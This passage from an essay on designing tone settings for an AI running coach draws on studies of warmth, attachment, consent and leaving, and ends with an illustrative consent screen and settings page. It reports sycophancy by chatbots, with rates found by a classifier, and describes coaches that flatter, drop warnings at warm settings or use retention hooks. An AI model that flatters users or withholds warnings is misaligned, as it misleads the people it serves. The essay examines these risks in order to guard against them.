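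A visible control can still mislead if something else also sets the tone. In ChatGPT, for example, a stored memory can override the style a user has picked. Maya's settings page should therefore list everything that affects the tone, including anything the coach has inferred, and let her restore the default in one step.

Maya may also want to know when the tone changes without her touching the control. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle model updates, which would cover a new default voice but not a message softened for her alone. The International Coaching Federation encourages AI coaches to explain their actions, but it requires only public documents about how the system generally makes decisions. Maya could therefore read that her coach "adapts to your mood" without being told which messages it had adapted.

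A coach that changed tone less often would need fewer notices. One counsellor told Shirvani and colleagues that users are more likely to trust a chatbot and feel in control if its tone stays within clear, predictable boundaries. The researchers suggest updating a self-clone after repeated patterns rather than single disclosures, because otherwise it may follow passing moods. A coach built this way would not change its tone after one bad evening, though it might after three bad weeks.

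Limiting the slider's range is difficult because the right limit depends on the risk. Judging by Shi and colleagues' tests, removing the most extreme warmth might protect accuracy, but people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became most attached at moderate warmth. The American Psychological Association's advice to reduce features that make a chatbot seem human may work better against attachment.

The gloomy end of the tone range may need a limit too. Shirvani and colleagues' interviewees feared that a clone could reinforce a user's harsh view of themselves, and one prospective user described an "echo chamber of negative thoughts". Yet some people in the slider experiment wanted gloomier messages after a failure. Fang and colleagues' prompt allowed gloomier messages but required resilience at every setting.

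### The same facts in every tone

If the warning about the race disappears when Maya sets the tone to +2, her choice of tone also changes what information she gets, and nobody has told her. This would violate Kelley and Riedl's ideal that personalisation should change emotional tone but not what the model asserts. The OpenAI *Model Spec* has a similar rule that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. That rule covers wording rather than tone settings, but the same principle could apply to both.

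OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Maya's claim that another week off won't matter is one such premise.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in the model, and that the company can train and test them separately. The experiments partly support this. Warmth alone did no detectable harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but Ibrahim and colleagues' models made more mistakes after being trained to be warmer. Developers may be able to make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic, but they have to test for this.

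Some developers have begun to measure how well their models follow such rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for OpenAI's models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave praise in proportion to merit.

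A passage quoted by Willison in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* reports that a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations studied, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A low average can hide a high rate in one subject, so a coaching company needs figures for coaching. It would also need to know whether the classifier can distinguish a gentle warning from no warning.

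Praise should meet the same standard as factual claims. The International Coaching Federation expects praise to be "accurate, honest, and pleasantly surprising" only at the advanced level. Its basic requirement is that coaches note and celebrate the client's progress.

### Consent that expires

A tone that Maya chose in January may not suit her in June. Human coaches revisit their agreements with clients, and the federation's AI standards require clients to agree before most new uses of the AI coach. But nobody appears to have proposed that permission for a tone should expire.

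There is a good case for asking users to renew their consent, since preferences about tone can change quickly. But months with a warm coach may themselves lead Maya to want more warmth, which weakens renewal as a safeguard. The developer would learn more from her renewal if she first spent a few days with a plainer tone and then chose between the two.

### Time in the app, dependence and leaving

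According to the Emotional AI Lab's summary, IEEE 7014.1 recommends designing for wellbeing, "not time-on-app". If Maya's company followed this, it would have to drop the engagement version of her coach. But it could still tune the tone for star ratings, which can also train a model to flatter. The company should therefore tell users what it tunes the tone for, whether that is ratings, completed runs or nothing.

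Outsiders can't easily check such a statement. The American Psychological Association wants independent audits before release, followed by regular human review of a representative sample of conversations. Such a sample might not catch a model that manipulates only a few users. If 2% of conversations contain harmful advice, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

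0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.13.

The reviewers would probably see one or two, but they might dismiss them as flukes.

The association advises people to watch for signs of dependence, such as hiding their use of a chatbot or preferring it to human company. It also asks researchers to identify when an attachment becomes unhealthy and to test automated ways of responding. Companies can already search for signs on a large scale. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, Axios reported. But searching Maya's diary for signs of dependence conflicts with her mental privacy. A less intrusive check would compare how often she opens the app with how often she runs. If she keeps opening the app more often while running less, the coach could suggest fewer messages without having analysed her feelings.

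The association also recommends break reminders and limits on memory. Neither seems well suited to a coach that sends one short message a day. Memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and Maya's coach needs to remember her injuries. Break reminders make more sense for long conversations, though Shirvani and colleagues doubt that they can fully counter the appeal of a familiar, always-available clone.

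The researchers put more emphasis on how users leave. They say users should be able to delete their clone easily and to step back when a conversation keeps repeating itself. They also suggest "soft landings" modelled on how therapists finish a course of treatment, in which the user reviews what they have learned and, if necessary, moves on to human support. Maya's coach, for example, could help her write a plan for training without it.

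No one has tested such endings, and a company could use them as another way to keep people from leaving. "Before you go, let's look back at your progress" closely resembles the hook that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The app should complete the cancellation before offering the review.

### A consent screen and settings page

The following screen and settings are an illustration, not taken from any product or standard. Maya sees the screen when she sets up the app.

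> **May your coach guess your mood?**
>
> If you agree, it will use your evening notes to guess how you feel, and may make its messages gentler or livelier. It won't analyse your voice or heart rate. The facts and advice will stay the same.
>
> If you don't agree, you'll get the tone you choose in Settings, and everything else will work as usual.
>
> **[No, I'll choose the tone]** **[Yes, for 90 days]**

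The buttons are the same size, and if she chooses "No", the app doesn't ask again. Her settings page looks like this.

| Setting | Choices | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | −2 to +2 | 0 |
| Expressiveness | −2 to +2 | 0 |
| Calmness | −2 to +2 | 0 |
| Guess my mood | Off, or on for 90 days | Off |
| Race warnings | Always show, or hide until a date I choose | Always show |
| Why this tone? | A dated list of changes and the reasons for them | Available at any time |
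| Leave | Pause messages, delete mood guesses, close account | One tap, then confirm |

Above the sliders, the page shows today's message in a plain tone and again at the settings she is considering. If the second version leaves something out, she can report it. Changes to the sliders take effect immediately. If she chooses to hide race warnings, the change takes effect the next morning, which gives her time to reconsider. She can turn the warnings back on immediately.

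Mood guessing is off by default, in keeping with the American Psychological Association's principle that default settings should be the most protective ones. The 90-day limit is arbitrary. The sentence about facts and advice is the most important one on the consent screen, because Maya can't verify it by comparing a few messages. Unless the developer has tested the coach at every setting, she is agreeing to something the company can't honestly promise.

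### Objections to relying on consent

The International Coaching Federation's framework calls for explicit consent to each intervention, which could mean 365 requests a year for a daily message. People soon stop reading such requests, and Maya would be tapping "Yes" without looking by the end of the first week. The illustrated app asks once and, if Maya agrees, about four times a year after that. It doesn't need to ask permission to use a slider setting, because she expresses her choice by moving the slider.

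Consent is also less reliable when someone is upset. The American Psychological Association warns that chatbots may reinforce a cycle of worry and reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Such a person might choose the most soothing tone just when more reassurance would make that cycle worse. Shirvani and colleagues' interviewees recommended preparing people in advance, much as therapists do in the first phase of treatment, with consent forms and a plan in case something goes wrong.

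But people setting up an app may be too optimistic to know what they will need later, and it would be unkind to make Maya wait until morning for a gentler message. The illustrated page therefore delays only the choice that hides information.

Shirvani and colleagues acknowledge that constantly reminding users that a clone is artificial could make it less absorbing. They propose explaining that it is artificial at set-up and in the controls, then not interrupting the conversation unless there is a safety concern. The clone would add a reminder when a user asks it to infer their deep motives or make a high-stakes recommendation, because people may then mistake its guess for special insight into themselves.

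The evidence on disclosure is mixed. In Goupil and colleagues' experiment, an altered voice had no effect on people who noticed the alteration, but in Costa and colleagues' experiment it still did. Flattery worked even on people who believed it came from an AI, so disclosure can also fail to prevent harm.

A gentle written message can still comfort someone who knows why it is gentle, just as people take comfort from a friend who is obviously being kind because they have had a bad week. But the notice could hurt if Maya opened the app and read "Gentler today because you seem low". Keeping the reasons in a list she can open when she likes seems a fair compromise, provided she agreed to the practice beforehand. If a softer tone helps her only while she doesn't know about it, the developer should probably not use it.

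The most serious objection is that letting users choose the tone shifts responsibility onto them. If Maya complains that her coach never warned her, the company can reply that she set positivity to +2. The American Psychological Association argues that the most vulnerable people shouldn't bear the burden of navigating risky, unregulated products. With a tone slider, those people may be the lonely users who choose the warmest coach.

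A user can judge whether a message sounds pleasant, but can't see which warnings the model left out, what behavior its developers rewarded or how it treats other users. The developer should remain responsible for those things whatever the user has agreed to. That means keeping the facts the same when the tone changes, not tuning messages to increase the time users spend with the product, and making it easy to leave.

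Voluntary standards can describe these duties but can't make a company accept them. McStay (2025), in *Emulated Empathy*, argues for combining such standards with regulation. The Emotional AI Lab suggests that courts could cite IEEE 7014.1 as evidence of what counts as reasonable design. That could give IEEE 7014.1 some force in lawsuits like those against chatbot companies, even against a developer that never agreed to follow it.
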